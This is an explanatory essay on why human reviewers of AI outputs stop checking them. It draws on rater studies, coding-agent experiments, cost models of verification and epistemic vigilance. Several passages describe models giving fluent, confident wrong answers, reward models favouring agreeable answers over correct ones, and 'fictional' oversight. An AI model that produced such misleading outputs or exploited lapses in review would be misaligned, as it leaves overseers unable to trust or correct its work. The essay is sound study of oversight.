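# Why human reviewers stop checking AI outputs when checking seems futile

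## What checking AI outputs involves and what it means to stop

Organisations that use AI systems often have a person, the reviewer, judge an output before anyone accepts it, acts on it or trains a model on it. Policy documents usually call this a "human in the loop", and Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act sets requirements for such oversight of high-risk systems. The arrangement protects people only if the reviewer looks for errors, and reviewers sometimes stop looking but continue to approve outputs. In *Who wants to be the human in the loop?*, the behavioural scientist Michael Hallsworth objects that the Act leaves open whether reviewers will be motivated to do the job, or how long they could keep it up.

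### Rating, approving and signing off

Some reviewers work while a model is still in training. A paid rater reads a prompt and two answers from the model, then marks which answer is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes how developers use these ratings in training. They use many comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a single score. The first model then produces many new answers, the reward model scores them, and the developers adjust the first model to make high-scoring answers more likely. A rater's judgement therefore also affects answers that no rater reads.

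The Bradley-Terry model is the usual way to turn raters' pairwise choices into reward scores. It sets the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B at σ(r_A − r_B), where r is an answer's reward score and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Training fits the scores to the raters' choices. Suppose that when the more polished answer contains an error, 30% of raters check and pick the correct answer while 70% go by polish. The correct answer's fitted score is then ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, lower than the wrong answer's, and further training pushes the model towards polished errors. Hiring more raters who behave the same way would make the estimate of this gap more precise but would not correct it.

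Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, make this point more generally about raters under strain. Averaging more labels reduces independent errors but does not remove a lasting shift in one direction. They present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and have not shown the effect in any deployed model. Evidence is firmer that labels may not always reflect considered judgement. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, removed the most inconsistent annotators from rating data and found that the majority verdict on harm flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Inconsistency has many causes, so this figure does not measure how many raters had stopped checking. Human ratings also matter less than they once did because, as Lambert explains, AI models now supply much of the feedback, and developers train on tasks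 such as mathematics where a program can verify the answer.

Software developers do a different kind of review when they approve the work of a coding agent, a program that takes a goal, edits files and runs tests by itself. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) simulated this review in a laboratory. Thirty-six people with at least basic Python skills each completed six tasks with an agent. In two of the six, the agent's code contained a silent defect, an error that causes no failed test, crash or other visible sign. The supplied tests passed, but the instructions had explained that they covered only basic functionality. Participants found and fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5.

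When a reviewer signs off on AI-drafted prose, such as a briefing or a legal filing, no error message flags a false citation. The law blog Property Insurance Coverage Law cites an August 2026 story in the *Los Angeles Times* about invented case law in an insurance company's court filings. Invented cases are easy to look up, but Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) points to material that is harder to check, such as plausible citations and summaries that are mostly correct. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (2026), which draws on policing, attributes the difficulty to how work is divided between the reviewer and the AI. With a narrow tool, the reviewer decides whether a result makes sense in a wider context they know. A general-purpose model does the analysis itself, so the reviewer has to examine that analysis, which takes the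 time and expertise the organisation hoped to save.

### What a check consists of

Checking an output means trying to find out whether it is right, not just whether it looks right. For example, a developer can check an agent's code by going back to the requirements, picking a case the tests may have left out, working out what the code should return, and running it. Reading the agent's summary and seeing that the tests passed only shows the developer how the work looks. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026), experienced developers often do less than a full check, taking an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it will do and assuming that code is correct if it passes its unit tests.

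In *Catching AI's mistakes is a mental burden* (2026), Karen Feigh, a cognitive engineer at Georgia Tech, explains why this work is hard to sustain. She uses "verification burden" to mean the time and mental energy people spend deciding whether an AI output is accurate and appropriate. One executive assistant told Feigh that she now sets aside time to check AI-drafted itineraries and briefings because she has caught so many problems in them. A person drafting a briefing generally knows when it is finished, or at least good enough, but a checker has to choose what to examine and how, without knowing whether there is an error, where it might be or what form it would take.

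Finding no errors in an output makes an error less likely but never rules one out, so the reviewer has to decide when to stop checking. Suppose that one output in twenty contains an error and that a careful reading catches half of all errors. After one reading that finds nothing, the chance of an error falls from 5% to about 2.6%. A second clean reading, if it is as good as the first and independent of it, lowers the chance to about 1.3%. In practice, a second reading usually lowers it less, because people tend to overlook the same thing twice.

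Finding an error also prolongs the work, because correction and rechecking follow. Feigh cites research in which people were less likely to fix an error they had identified if the fix took more effort. A reviewer who finds nothing has nothing to show for the work, and an hour of good checking can feel wasted. Feigh also recalls a problem that the engineer David Woods described in 1985, in which the machine has practical authority over the work but the human remains responsible for it.

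This problem is older than language models. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, described it in process plants, with examples from aircraft cockpits. Engineers install automatic control because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working. If the computer makes decisions faster than a person can and uses more factors, the operator cannot follow those decisions in real time and can only judge whether they seem acceptable. Bainbridge called this "an impossible task", and added that unused skills decay and that operators do not monitor a system effectively once it has run acceptably for a long time.

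### Disengagement, futility and their neighbours

Disengagement means accepting outputs without checking them as a habit. A developer who approves one change without checking it on a Friday afternoon has only lapsed, unless they have stopped opening the files at all. One possible reason for the habit is perceived futility, the reviewer's belief that checking will not improve the result. A reviewer who believes this may still check out of duty, and it is also possible to disengage without ever having held the belief.

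Reviewers can believe that checking is futile for different reasons. One thinks that errors exist but that no available check would reveal them. Another could find the errors but expects that nobody would act on a report. Both may be right, in which case urging them to check will not solve the problem. A reviewer who skips checks because errors are rare, by contrast, accepts that a check would occasionally help but doubts that it is worth the effort. If an output looks right, the reviewer may never consider whether a check would help, because nothing has triggered epistemic vigilance, the mental processes by which people assess whether to believe what they are told. Perceived futility most closely resembles learned helplessness, the passivity that follows uncontrollable outcomes and persists after control returns.

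Fatigue is a shortage of capacity. A tired reviewer may believe that checking matters and still do it badly, but should improve after rest. Fatigue can also lead to disengagement. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes how repeated approval requests reduce scrutiny until review becomes reflexive, and how reviewers may then disengage. Hallsworth worries that people too exhausted to catch errors will stop caring whether they catch them.

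Reviewers who lose skill catch fewer errors per check, though they may check just as often. A lawyer who has not drafted an argument in years may read every line of an AI draft and still miss a weak step. The lawyer may come to feel, with some reason, that checking is futile, but may also fail to notice the loss of skill.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice instead of seeking and weighing evidence oneself. It produces errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the machine gave no warning, and errors of commission, where a person acts on wrong advice. *AI is Making People Worse at Spotting Mistakes* (Illingworth, 2026) reports an October 2026 study by researchers from Stanford University and the UK AI Security Institute, in which 416 people judged an AI's answers, some alone and some with an AI assistant. People caught 36.7% of the AI's errors alone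 and 20.6% with the assistant. Overall accuracy hardly changed, because the assistant helped when the AI's answers were right. Participants with the assistant were still judging the answers, but they relied on a second AI that sometimes misled them.

Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system that has proved reliable. A complacent reviewer expects no errors, whereas a reviewer who thinks checking is futile may expect many. In their classic review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) found that complacency arises when other tasks compete for a person's attention, and that practice alone does not cure it. Training and instructions did not prevent automation bias either, and both problems affected experts as well as novices. They concluded that complacency and automation bias overlap, with attention central to both.

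A considered decision to delegate may not be a failure. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI, several of whom chose to check less when the stakes were low or they had gained some confidence in the system. One said they would not use an AI output directly for a high-priority task. People who set such limits deliberately can also revise them. Other interviewees noticed only afterwards that they had accepted something without evaluating it. This fits the account in *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025), which describes overreliance as typically unintentional. The line between deliberate and unintentional reliance is not always clear, since one interviewee knew they were checking too little, disapproved of it and blamed a lack of discipline.

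### Why an approval does not reveal its cause

Whichever of these reviewers clicks "approve", the log will record a name, a time and a verdict. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) uses the phrase "fictional human oversight" for arrangements that keep the appearance of human control without its substance. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) says that the amount of code passing through a human gate does not measure how deeply the code was reviewed, or whether the gate changed any verdict.

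Watching reviewers more closely helps only in part. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, people who resolved a silent defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it. They also spent more of that time without typing (62% compared with 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. But people who aren't typing may also be distracted, and one interviewee described scrolling through YouTube while an agent worked. Typing speed and cursor movement did not distinguish good reviews from bad ones. Even when review time does indicate that a review was shallow, it doesn't show why. A reviewer may approve an output in two minutes out of exhaustion, trust or resignation. Finding the reason requires asking the reviewer, or changing one condition and seeing whether they start checking again. For example, a lighter workload should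 help an exhausted reviewer but do little for one who believes that nobody reads the reports.

### A running example

A software team uses an agent that submits 100 code changes a day. On average, five of them contain a serious defect, so the error rate, p, is 0.05. The defects are silent, and all 100 changes pass their automatic tests. Each defect the reviewer misses costs the team 2,000, and each minute of checking costs 1, in the same unit of money. If the reviewer approves everything unread, the expected loss is 10,000 a day.

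Two more quantities depend on the reviewer and the workplace. The detection chance, d, is the probability that a check exposes an error when there is one. Authority, a, is the probability that the team acts on an error the reviewer reports. Multiplying p by d gives the find rate, the share of checks that turn up a real error. If d is 0.5, the find rate is 2.5%, so a reviewer who checks all 100 changes will find errors in only two or three of them on a typical day.

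## When a check is worth its cost

A check is worth making if the loss it is likely to prevent is greater than its cost and the harm it does. In the running example, checking a code change saves the team 2,000 only if the change contains a defect, the reviewer spots it and the team acts on the report. The check also takes time, and the reviewer may reject a change that has no defect.

### The value of a single check

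The chance that a check prevents a loss is p × d × a, and multiplying this by L, the loss averted, gives the average benefit. To work out the harm, let f be the chance that the reviewer wrongly rejects a good output and R the cost of doing so, such as the hours a team spends investigating code that had nothing wrong with it. With c as the cost of the check itself, the net value is:

p·d·a·L − (1 − p)·f·R − c

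Suppose the reviewer spends ten minutes on each change, at a cost of 10, and finds half the defects. If the team acts on every report, the benefit per change is 0.05 × 0.5 × 1 × 2,000, or 50. If the reviewer also rejects 5% of good changes, and each wrong rejection costs 200, false alarms cost 0.95 × 0.05 × 200, or 9.5 per change. Subtracting the costs of review and false alarms leaves a net benefit of 30.5 per change, or about 3,050 a day.

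False alarms are easy to forget, but *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) points out that if they had no limit or penalty, a reviewer could detect every error by rejecting everything. The formula includes the full R for each false alarm. A team that ignores most reports will also ignore many false alarms, so R should be lower for that team.

### Nothing to find, no way to find it, no effect

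The benefit of a check is a product of several factors, so it is negligible if any one of them is near zero. Ignoring false alarms for now, a ten-minute check makes sense only if its average benefit is worth more than ten minutes.

Checking finds little when the AI rarely makes mistakes. With d at 0.5 and a at 1, it stops being worthwhile once the error rate falls below 1%. But it takes many checks to establish that the rate is that low. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) gives a rule of thumb: a reviewer can be 95% confident that the error rate is below a threshold if the number of outputs audited without finding an error is at least 3 divided by that threshold. For a 1% threshold, that is about 300 outputs. The rule assumes that audits catch every error, and a reviewer who catches only half would need about 600.

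A reviewer may also be unable to find the errors that exist. With p at 5%, the detection chance has to exceed 10% for the check to be worth its cost. A reviewer who catches one defect in 20 gains 5 from a check that costs 10, and would do better to approve the change unread. The same is true of a reviewer whose AI makes serious errors only 0.5% of the time, but unread approvals cost that team about 1,000 a day, compared with 10,000 for the team whose errors are hard to detect.

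The last factor is authority, or how often the team acts on the reviewer's reports. If the reviewer finds half the defects but the team acts on only one report in ten, the check again gains 5 and costs 10. Better tools for finding errors would not make the check worthwhile, since even a reviewer who found every defect would only break even. A check can also fail to repay its cost when several factors are moderately low. With an error rate of 3%, a detection chance of 30% and a team that acts on half the reports, the benefit is 9, which is less than the cost of 10.

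### When the reviewer is wrong more often than the output

A check can also do harm, even if it takes no time. Suppose the AI improves until only 2% of its outputs contain an error. The reviewer catches 40% of these errors, the team acts on every report, and each caught error saves 2,000, so the check gains an average of 0.02 × 0.4 × 2,000 = 16 per output. The reviewer also rejects 10% of good outputs, and each wrong rejection loses 200, so the check loses an average of 0.98 × 0.10 × 200 = 19.6 per output. The net loss is 3.6 per output, not counting the reviewer's time.

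In 1,000 outputs, this reviewer would catch eight of the 20 errors and reject 98 outputs that were right, so only about one rejection in 13 would be correct. Counting misses and false alarms together, the reviewer's verdict is wrong 11% of the time, while the AI is wrong 2% of the time. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) applies this comparison to AI systems that check other AI systems. When a verifier's verdict replaces the original answer, the expected reduction in error is the answer's error rate minus the verifier's. That rule treats all mistakes as equally serious. In the example, a missed error is ten times as serious as a false alarm, so the check comes close to breaking even.

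Leaving aside the reviewer's time, a check is worthwhile only if d/f is greater than (1 − p)·R/(p·a·L). At an error rate of 5%, the reviewer must be at least 1.9 times as likely to reject a bad output as a good one. The required ratio rises to 4.9 at an error rate of 2% and almost 20 at 0.5%, but this reviewer's ratio is only 4. So as the AI improves, a reviewer can go from useful to harmful even if their skill stays the same.

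Experts make such mistakes too. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics, most of which a world expert could solve in about a day or less. The agents' final answers were compared with solutions from the physicists who had contributed the problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with web search and other tools, got 49 right at an average cost of under $3 each. The graders had at first marked several more of its answers wrong, but the contributing experts then found subtle errors in their own solutions. Once they corrected these errors, the model's answer was right in every such case.

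Chandra and colleagues do not say how many answers this affected, and they ran the full set only once per agent. Their account also covers only answers that differed from the reference solution, so the comparison would not have revealed a mistake that the model and the expert both made. Still, these graders had a worked solution, which most reviewers do not, and they avoided false alarms only by checking the rejection as well as the answer.

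Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, found the same problem on a larger scale. Physicists audited questions from existing benchmarks on which graders had rejected every attempt by another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Across three benchmarks drawn from public exercises and examinations, they traced 148 of 152 cases to faulty grading or faulty questions and four to the model. On two of the three, the main cause was grading software that could fail to recognise a correct answer written in a different form. These results show that almost all rejections can be wrong when the model is strong and the checking is crude. Because the sample includes only rejected answers, it cannot show how often graders reject correct ones.

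### How long to keep looking

So far each check has taken ten minutes, but reviewers can choose how long to spend. Suppose that in every minute of checking the reviewer has the same small chance of noticing an error that is there. After e minutes the detection chance is

d = 1 − exp(−k·e)

where k measures how easy errors are to find. The average time needed to find one is 1/k minutes, so a k of 0.2 means five minutes and a k of 0.01 means 100. Early minutes achieve the most. With k at 0.2, the first ten minutes expose 86% of errors and the next ten only another 12%.

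To keep the algebra short, set false alarms to zero and write B for p·a·L, the expected loss that a perfect check would avert. Let c now stand for the cost of one minute. Spending e minutes is worth B·(1 − exp(−k·e)) − c·e. An extra minute brings in about k·B·exp(−k·e) and costs c, so the reviewer should continue until the two are equal. Solving for e gives the best effort:

e* = ln(k·B/c)/k

If k·B is no more than c, the first minute of checking brings in no more than it costs, so the best effort is zero. In the running example, B is 100 and c is 1, which gives the following results.

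| k | Average minutes to find an error | Best effort in minutes | Share of errors found | Net value per output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 5 | 15 | 95% | 80 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 32 | 80% | 48 |
| 0.027 | 37 | 37 | 63% | 26 |
| 0.015 | 67 | 27 | 33% | 6 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

As outputs get harder to audit, the best amount of time to spend checking rises at first, because errors take longer to find and are still worth finding. It peaks at about 37 minutes, then falls to zero before errors become three times as hard to find as they were at the peak. The error rate is 5% in every row, so a reviewer who sensibly gives up at the bottom of the table still lets five defects a day through. Review times alone would give little warning of this drop, since they are longest shortly before it.

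These figures illustrate a mechanism and are not measurements of real reviewers. They are only valid if each output contains at most one error that matters and the chance of noticing it stays the same from minute to minute. The reviewer must also decide in advance how long to look, know p, k and a, and care about the team's whole loss. The reviewer needs enough time as well, and even 15 minutes on each of 100 changes a day would take 25 hours.

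The collapse is sharper when false alarms are included. If every check, however short, carries the earlier average loss of 9.5 from wrongly rejecting good changes, the best checking time drops from about 31 minutes straight to zero when k falls to roughly 0.017. Below that value, no check of any length gains enough to offset the loss. Time spent getting to know the code before the search can begin would have a similar effect.

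Lijo uses the same detection curve, which comes from Koopman's work on search theory in the 1940s, but varies the error rate instead of the difficulty of finding errors. In one of Lijo's examples, an error takes an average of five minutes to find, ten minutes to repair and 600 minutes to deal with if it slips through. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than about 0.85% of outputs contain an error. Above the threshold, the best checking time grows with the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of outputs that go out with an error stays constant. Lijo concludes that a better model makes the work faster but doesn't reduce the errors that remain. In the running example with k at 0.2, cutting the error rate from 5% to 0.5% would shorten the best check from 15 minutes to about 3.5, but 0.25% of changes would still go out with a defect. Lijo found that the logarithmic rule fails for other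 plausible detection curves.

Lijo also ran an experiment with AI models, not people, as the reviewers. An AI reviewer could look up any of the nine figures in a short financial brief before approving it. The instructions counted each lookup as three minutes and each missed error as ten hours, so checking all nine figures saved time on average only when the error rate was above 4.5%. When Lijo told the reviewer the true error rate, 96% of reviews looked up either nothing or all nine figures, and the switch between the two came at error rates between 2% and 5%. Partial checks would still have been useful, since a single lookup caught about a third of the errors. The result is weak evidence about how people behave, because the reviewer was following time values written into its instructions, but it does show that a reviewer can switch from full checking to none over a small change in the stated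 error rate.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion using a theoretical model. In the model, a rational worker decides whether to hand a task to an AI and how much effort to put into verifying the result. Very small differences in the ability to verify can change a worker's behaviour, for example from delegating with checks to delegating without them. Some workers check too little for the organisation's good, without being biased or mistaken, because their own gains and losses differ from the organisation's.

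In the effort formula, suppose a developer feels only a tenth of the loss from a missed defect, so that B is 10 instead of 100. With k at 0.05, the team would want 32 minutes of checking. For the developer, k·B is 0.5, which is less than the value of a minute, so the best effort is zero and the developer is right that checking isn't worth their time.

### Work that people cannot afford to verify

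In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) apply a threshold of this kind to whole economies. They calculate the cost of verifying a task as the expert's wage multiplied by the time it takes for the outcome to become known, divided by the expert's experience. That time may be milliseconds for a compiler error and years for a venture capital investment. People can afford to verify a task if this cost is below the "verification budget", the most that anyone would pay for safety on that task. If AI can do the task cheaply but verification costs more than the budget, the task is in what they call the "Runaway Risk Zone", where firms have an incentive to use the output unverified.

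In the effort model, the condition for starting a check has the same form. Checking is worthwhile if c/k is less than B, meaning that the cost of a minute times the average number of minutes needed to find an error is below the expected loss at stake. Catalini and colleagues divide tasks into those that people can afford to verify and those they cannot. In the effort model, a reviewer's optimal effort falls well before a task becomes too expensive to verify. Near that threshold, a sensible reviewer still checks but finds few of the errors, so a task can count as verifiable even though most of its errors get through.

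The two models treat waiting differently. In Catalini and colleagues' model, a long delay before the truth emerges is expensive even if the reviewer does little work, because someone remains liable in the meantime. They also warn that hiring more experienced experts may not help, because although they verify faster, each check becomes more expensive if their wages rise faster than their speed. The model is theoretical, and they do not estimate how much work lies beyond the threshold.

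### Acting on beliefs about errors and checks

Reviewers rarely know the error rate or their own chance of finding an error, so they act on their beliefs about both. Surveys suggest that these beliefs affect checking roughly as the formula predicts.

Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work at least once a week. Participants described 936 tasks and reported thinking critically during 59% of them. For each task, they also rated their confidence in the AI, in their own ability to do the work and in their ability to evaluate the AI's output, all on five-point scales. Each extra point of confidence in the AI went with about half the odds of thinking critically (a coefficient of −0.69 in log odds). The odds were about 30% higher for each extra point of confidence in their own ability to do the work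 (0.26) and about 36% higher for each extra point of confidence in evaluating the output (0.31).

Being confident in the AI is close to believing that p is low, and being confident in one's ability to evaluate its output is close to believing that d is high. General trust in AI was not significantly linked to critical thinking, so people's beliefs about the particular task seem to have mattered more.

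The participants' own explanations also fit the formula. Among the reasons and obstacles they described, 83 people mentioned trust in the AI or reliance on it, 55 said the task was trivial and 44 lacked time. Another 58 had trouble inspecting the output, often because they did not know the subject. Improving the output was a problem for 72, and finding a fault is of little use to someone who cannot get it fixed. One participant had received criticism of a document that ChatGPT had helped to write and still did not know how to make it better. Eleven thought that critical thinking was not part of their job.

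These findings all come from people's own reports at one point in time. The survey also counted setting goals and rewriting prompts as "critical thinking", so the term covers more than checking. Confidence in the AI may reduce scrutiny, but people who rarely check closely may also stay confident because they notice few errors.

For *Alignment Debt*, Oyemike, Akpan and Hervé-Berdys (2025) surveyed 411 AI users in Kenya and Nigeria, of whom 84.6% said they cross-checked AI outputs against other sources. The figure was 91.5% among people who complained of wrong answers, misinformation or missing sources, and 80.8% among those who did not. This is consistent with people checking more when they believe errors are common. Among people who complained of slow loading or weak internet signals, 80.7% said they cross-checked, compared with 87.2% of the rest. A lower rate makes sense because a poor connection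 makes it harder to look things up, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The sample was young, highly educated and recruited largely through social media. The question also measured only whether people cross-checked, not how often or how well. The result is therefore compatible with the much poorer performance that Dissanayake and colleagues observed, where participants resolved fewer than half of the silent defects.

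People's beliefs about their ability to check AI answers may change as they use AI more. Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The share of participants who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. The share who felt able to check answers to difficult problems rose from 85.7% to 91.4%, then fell to 68.1%. For complex problems, it rose from 65.0% to 72.7%, then fell to 59.1%.

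Participants had much more faith in the answers themselves. In the last round, 93.8% believed that the AI's solution to the hardest test problem was correct, but only 47.8% of submitted answers were. The comparison is rough, because the researchers asked only people who had used ChatGPT on the problem whether they believed its solution. The three groups had 21, 36 and 23 members, people joined and left between rounds, and there was no control group. The researchers also didn't test anyone's ability to find errors, so the fall in confidence may reflect participants' loss of skill, a more realistic view of their own skill, or a change in who took part.

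If people do come to believe both that the AI is usually right and that they could not tell if it were wrong, each belief makes checking seem less worthwhile. Underestimating one's chance of finding an error can do more harm than overestimating it. In the effort model, a reviewer who believes k is 0.01 when it is really 0.05 does no checking and loses 48 per output. A reviewer who makes the opposite mistake spends 32 minutes on a search that is not worth starting, but loses only about 5. Lijo finds a similar imbalance in beliefs about the error rate. In the example where an error takes five minutes to find, a reviewer who believes the AI is ten times more accurate than it is can lose 33.5 minutes per task, while one who believes it is ten times less accurate loses about seven. A reviewer who spends 32 minutes on each output at least has a chance to notice that the searches find little, whereas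 one who has stopped checking gets no new evidence about how many errors a check would find.

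## What makes a reviewer doubt an output

Reviewers often check an output because something seems wrong as they read it. Few estimate an error rate before they start. A reviewer to whom nothing seems wrong may approve every output without ever deciding that checking is futile. *Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément and colleagues, 2010) gives the best-known account of how such doubts arise.

People depend on what others tell them, and others can misinform them, by mistake or on purpose. Sperber and colleagues consider mistakes the smaller worry, since other people are wrong about as often as we are and know things that we don't. But a speaker's interests rarely match the listener's exactly, so the speaker can sometimes gain by misleading the listener. If listeners had no defence against this, they might stop benefiting from listening. Sperber and colleagues infer that people have mental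 mechanisms for judging what they hear, and that these evolved along with the ability to communicate.

### Trusting without trusting blindly

In this account, vigilance is compatible with trust but is the opposite of blind trust. Sperber and colleagues compare it to walking down a crowded street. Pedestrians trust strangers not to bump into them, but they also track where the strangers are going, mostly without realizing it, and pay more attention when someone nearby walks erratically. A reviewer can likewise trust an AI system in general and still notice when one of its outputs looks odd.

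A listener assesses a claim while working to understand it. To understand the claim, the listener works out what it would mean if it were true, which requires tentative trust. If the listener comes across no reason to doubt the claim in the process, they accept it.

Some reasons for doubt concern the source. A reliable speaker has to know the subject and be willing to share what they know. The same person may meet both conditions on one topic and fail on another, but judging every speaker topic by topic takes effort, so people often rely on a general impression. They form these impressions quickly. Sperber and colleagues cite an experiment by Willis and Todorov in which trustworthiness ratings of faces shown in photographs for a tenth of a second correlated at 0.73 with ratings made without a time limit.

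A reviewer may also doubt an output because of its content. Suppose you believe that Gil is a doctor, and Lucy tells you that Gil is 22. Medical training takes many years, so either Lucy is wrong or Gil isn't a doctor. If you thought Lucy unreliable, you would dismiss what she said. If you were unsure of Gil's job, you would change your mind about that instead. If you trusted Lucy and were sure that Gil was a doctor, you would have to stop and decide which belief to give up.

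Nobody can compare a new claim with everything they know. Sperber and colleagues suggest that people compare it with the few beliefs that come to mind anyway as they work out what it means. This takes little effort, but the comparison is incomplete. A developer may know that some customers hold two accounts, yet see nothing wrong with code that assumes one account each, because nothing in the code brings those customers to mind. The developer would find the error by going through the requirements, but has no particular reason to do so.

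### Whether people believe first and doubt later

The psychologist Daniel Gilbert and his colleagues proposed that people automatically accept what they are told and only afterwards, if at all, reject it. Sperber and colleagues describe one of Gilbert's experiments, in which participants believed they were learning Hopi words. They read sentences such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by a signal that it was true or false. On some trials the experimenters distracted them as they took in the signal. As Gilbert had predicted, participants later tended to remember a false sentence as true if they had been distracted during its signal.

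If people treated all claims this way, any interruption could leave reviewers believing an output they would otherwise have rejected. Sperber and colleagues reply that the sentences were of no use to the participants, since nothing follows from learning that a Monishna is not a star. Vigilance takes effort, and people make little effort when a claim has no bearing on them. Hasson, Simmons and Todorov tested this in 2005 with similar experiments, using statements that would matter if they were false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and no longer found automatic acceptance.

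Sperber and colleagues also see a gap in the idea that people examine claims only when circumstances call for it, because recognising those circumstances already requires some vigilance.

None of these experiments involved AI, but the explanation implies that reviewers are more likely to doubt a claim when it matters to them. An error in a briefing may matter a great deal to the minister who will use it and hardly at all to a contractor who reviews 60 briefings a day and never hears what became of them. The contractor would then be more like the people learning Hopi words than those reading about Patrick. A reviewer who will have to defend the briefing in person has more reason to be suspicious, even if checking it takes the same effort.

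### Fluency, helpfulness and the absence of a motive

Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, argues that AI text can fail to put a reader on guard even when nobody intends to deceive. When a person explains a difficult subject fluently, that is some evidence that they understand it, because it is hard to do otherwise. A language model writes fluently whether or not its answer is right. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals". The fluency is real, but it does not carry the information it would carry in a person.

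Maynard says the same of helpfulness and apparent lack of motive. A colleague who patiently answers 20 questions gives up time to do so, which suggests goodwill, but a model gives up nothing by being patient. People have learned to discount a salesperson's praise for a product because they can see what the salesperson stands to gain. A chatbot usually has no visible stake in whether they believe it, which removes a common reason for suspicion without making the answer any more likely to be true.

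Training may add to the problem. Maynard cites Sharma and colleagues, who found that both human raters and reward models sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with the user to a correct one. Maynard also cites Fazio and colleagues, who found that statements seemed truer to participants when they were easier to process, even when they contradicted what participants already knew.

Maynard contrasts this with automation bias, in which people know that they are taking advice from a machine. Maynard's new hypothesis is that conversational AI triggers the social judgements people make about one another. This seems more plausible for someone chatting with an assistant than for someone reading a list of code changes, which has little warmth to respond to. Both readers see tidy formatting and fluent explanations.

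Maynard says that nobody has tested the hypothesis directly. The hypothesis also leads to the speculation that cognitively sophisticated users could be more vulnerable than others, because they tend to use AI more, may be more confident that they would notice a problem, and may be better at finding reasons for what they already believe. Maynard acknowledges that heavier use could just as well make them better judges.

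### How little a confident answer reveals

If models answered only when they knew the answer, readers would be right to take an unhesitating reply as a good sign. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* tests whether models do this, using hard factual questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Among the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the "hallucination rate" is the share on which it gives a wrong answer instead of a partial answer or an admission that it doesn't know.

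In autumn 2026 the rate was 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 11% for its Gemini 4 Carbon. It was 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), although only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly. Evidently, a model can answer many questions correctly and still often give a wrong answer when it should decline to answer.

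Suppose two models each answer 65 of 100 hard questions correctly, but one guesses on 4% of the remaining 35 and the other on 59%. The cautious model gives about one wrong answer, or 2% of the answers it gives, while the other gives about 21, or 24%. Both may sound equally sure, so a reader could not tell from the wording of a single answer which error rate applies. These questions are deliberately difficult, and the share of wrong answers should be lower in routine work.

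The results also count against Maynard's claim that language models have no native way to signal the limits of their knowledge. A model that guesses only 4% of the time signals those limits fairly well. Developers can influence how often a model guesses. Artificial Analysis (2025) blamed guessing on tests that reward correct answers without penalising wrong ones, since a model can then attempt every question without lowering its score.

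### Learning what to doubt

Much of people's vigilance is learned, so they may be able to adapt to sources that evolution did not prepare them for. Sperber and colleagues note that three-year-olds already prefer informants who have been accurate in the past, and Maynard points out that people became sceptical of advertising over the twentieth century. Reviewers might learn to distrust fluent AI text in the same way.

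Reviewers can only learn from errors they find out about. Maynard expects repeated failures to produce sensible scepticism if the failures are noticeable and people can trace them to the AI. The executive assistant in Feigh's account seems to have learned this way. Someone who reviews code with silent defects doesn't get this feedback, and may see each missed defect as another success.

An AI source also changes faster than most human sources do. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a hallucination rate of 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and 51% for GPT-6 Astra, on an earlier set of questions. A user who had learned to treat the older model's answers to hard questions as guesses would have been too suspicious of the newer one. Users can also become too trusting when their organisation switches to a supplier whose model guesses more.

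A more basic objection is that listeners' vigilance does little to protect them. Michaelian (2013), in *The Evolution of Testimony*, replies to Sperber and colleagues that people can rely on what others say mainly because speakers are usually honest. Part of the evidence comes from lie-detection research, in which people typically distinguish lies from truths with about 54% accuracy, compared with about 50% for guessing. Sperber and colleagues accept that detecting lies from behaviour is hard, noting that even trained people struggle and that adults have trouble spotting the lies of three-year-olds.

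Both sides therefore agree on the main finding but disagree about its importance. Lie-detection studies mostly test whether people can read a speaker's behaviour. They provide less evidence on whether people notice when a claim contradicts something they know. Reviewers need this second kind of vigilance most, because an AI output has no facial expression and most of its errors are not lies. Still, if Michaelian is right, AI has no strong defence to bypass, because people's vigilance was already weak. An organisation would then gain more from a model that answers correctly, or indicates when it can't, than from telling reviewers to be more suspicious.

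### When the AI's answer is wrong

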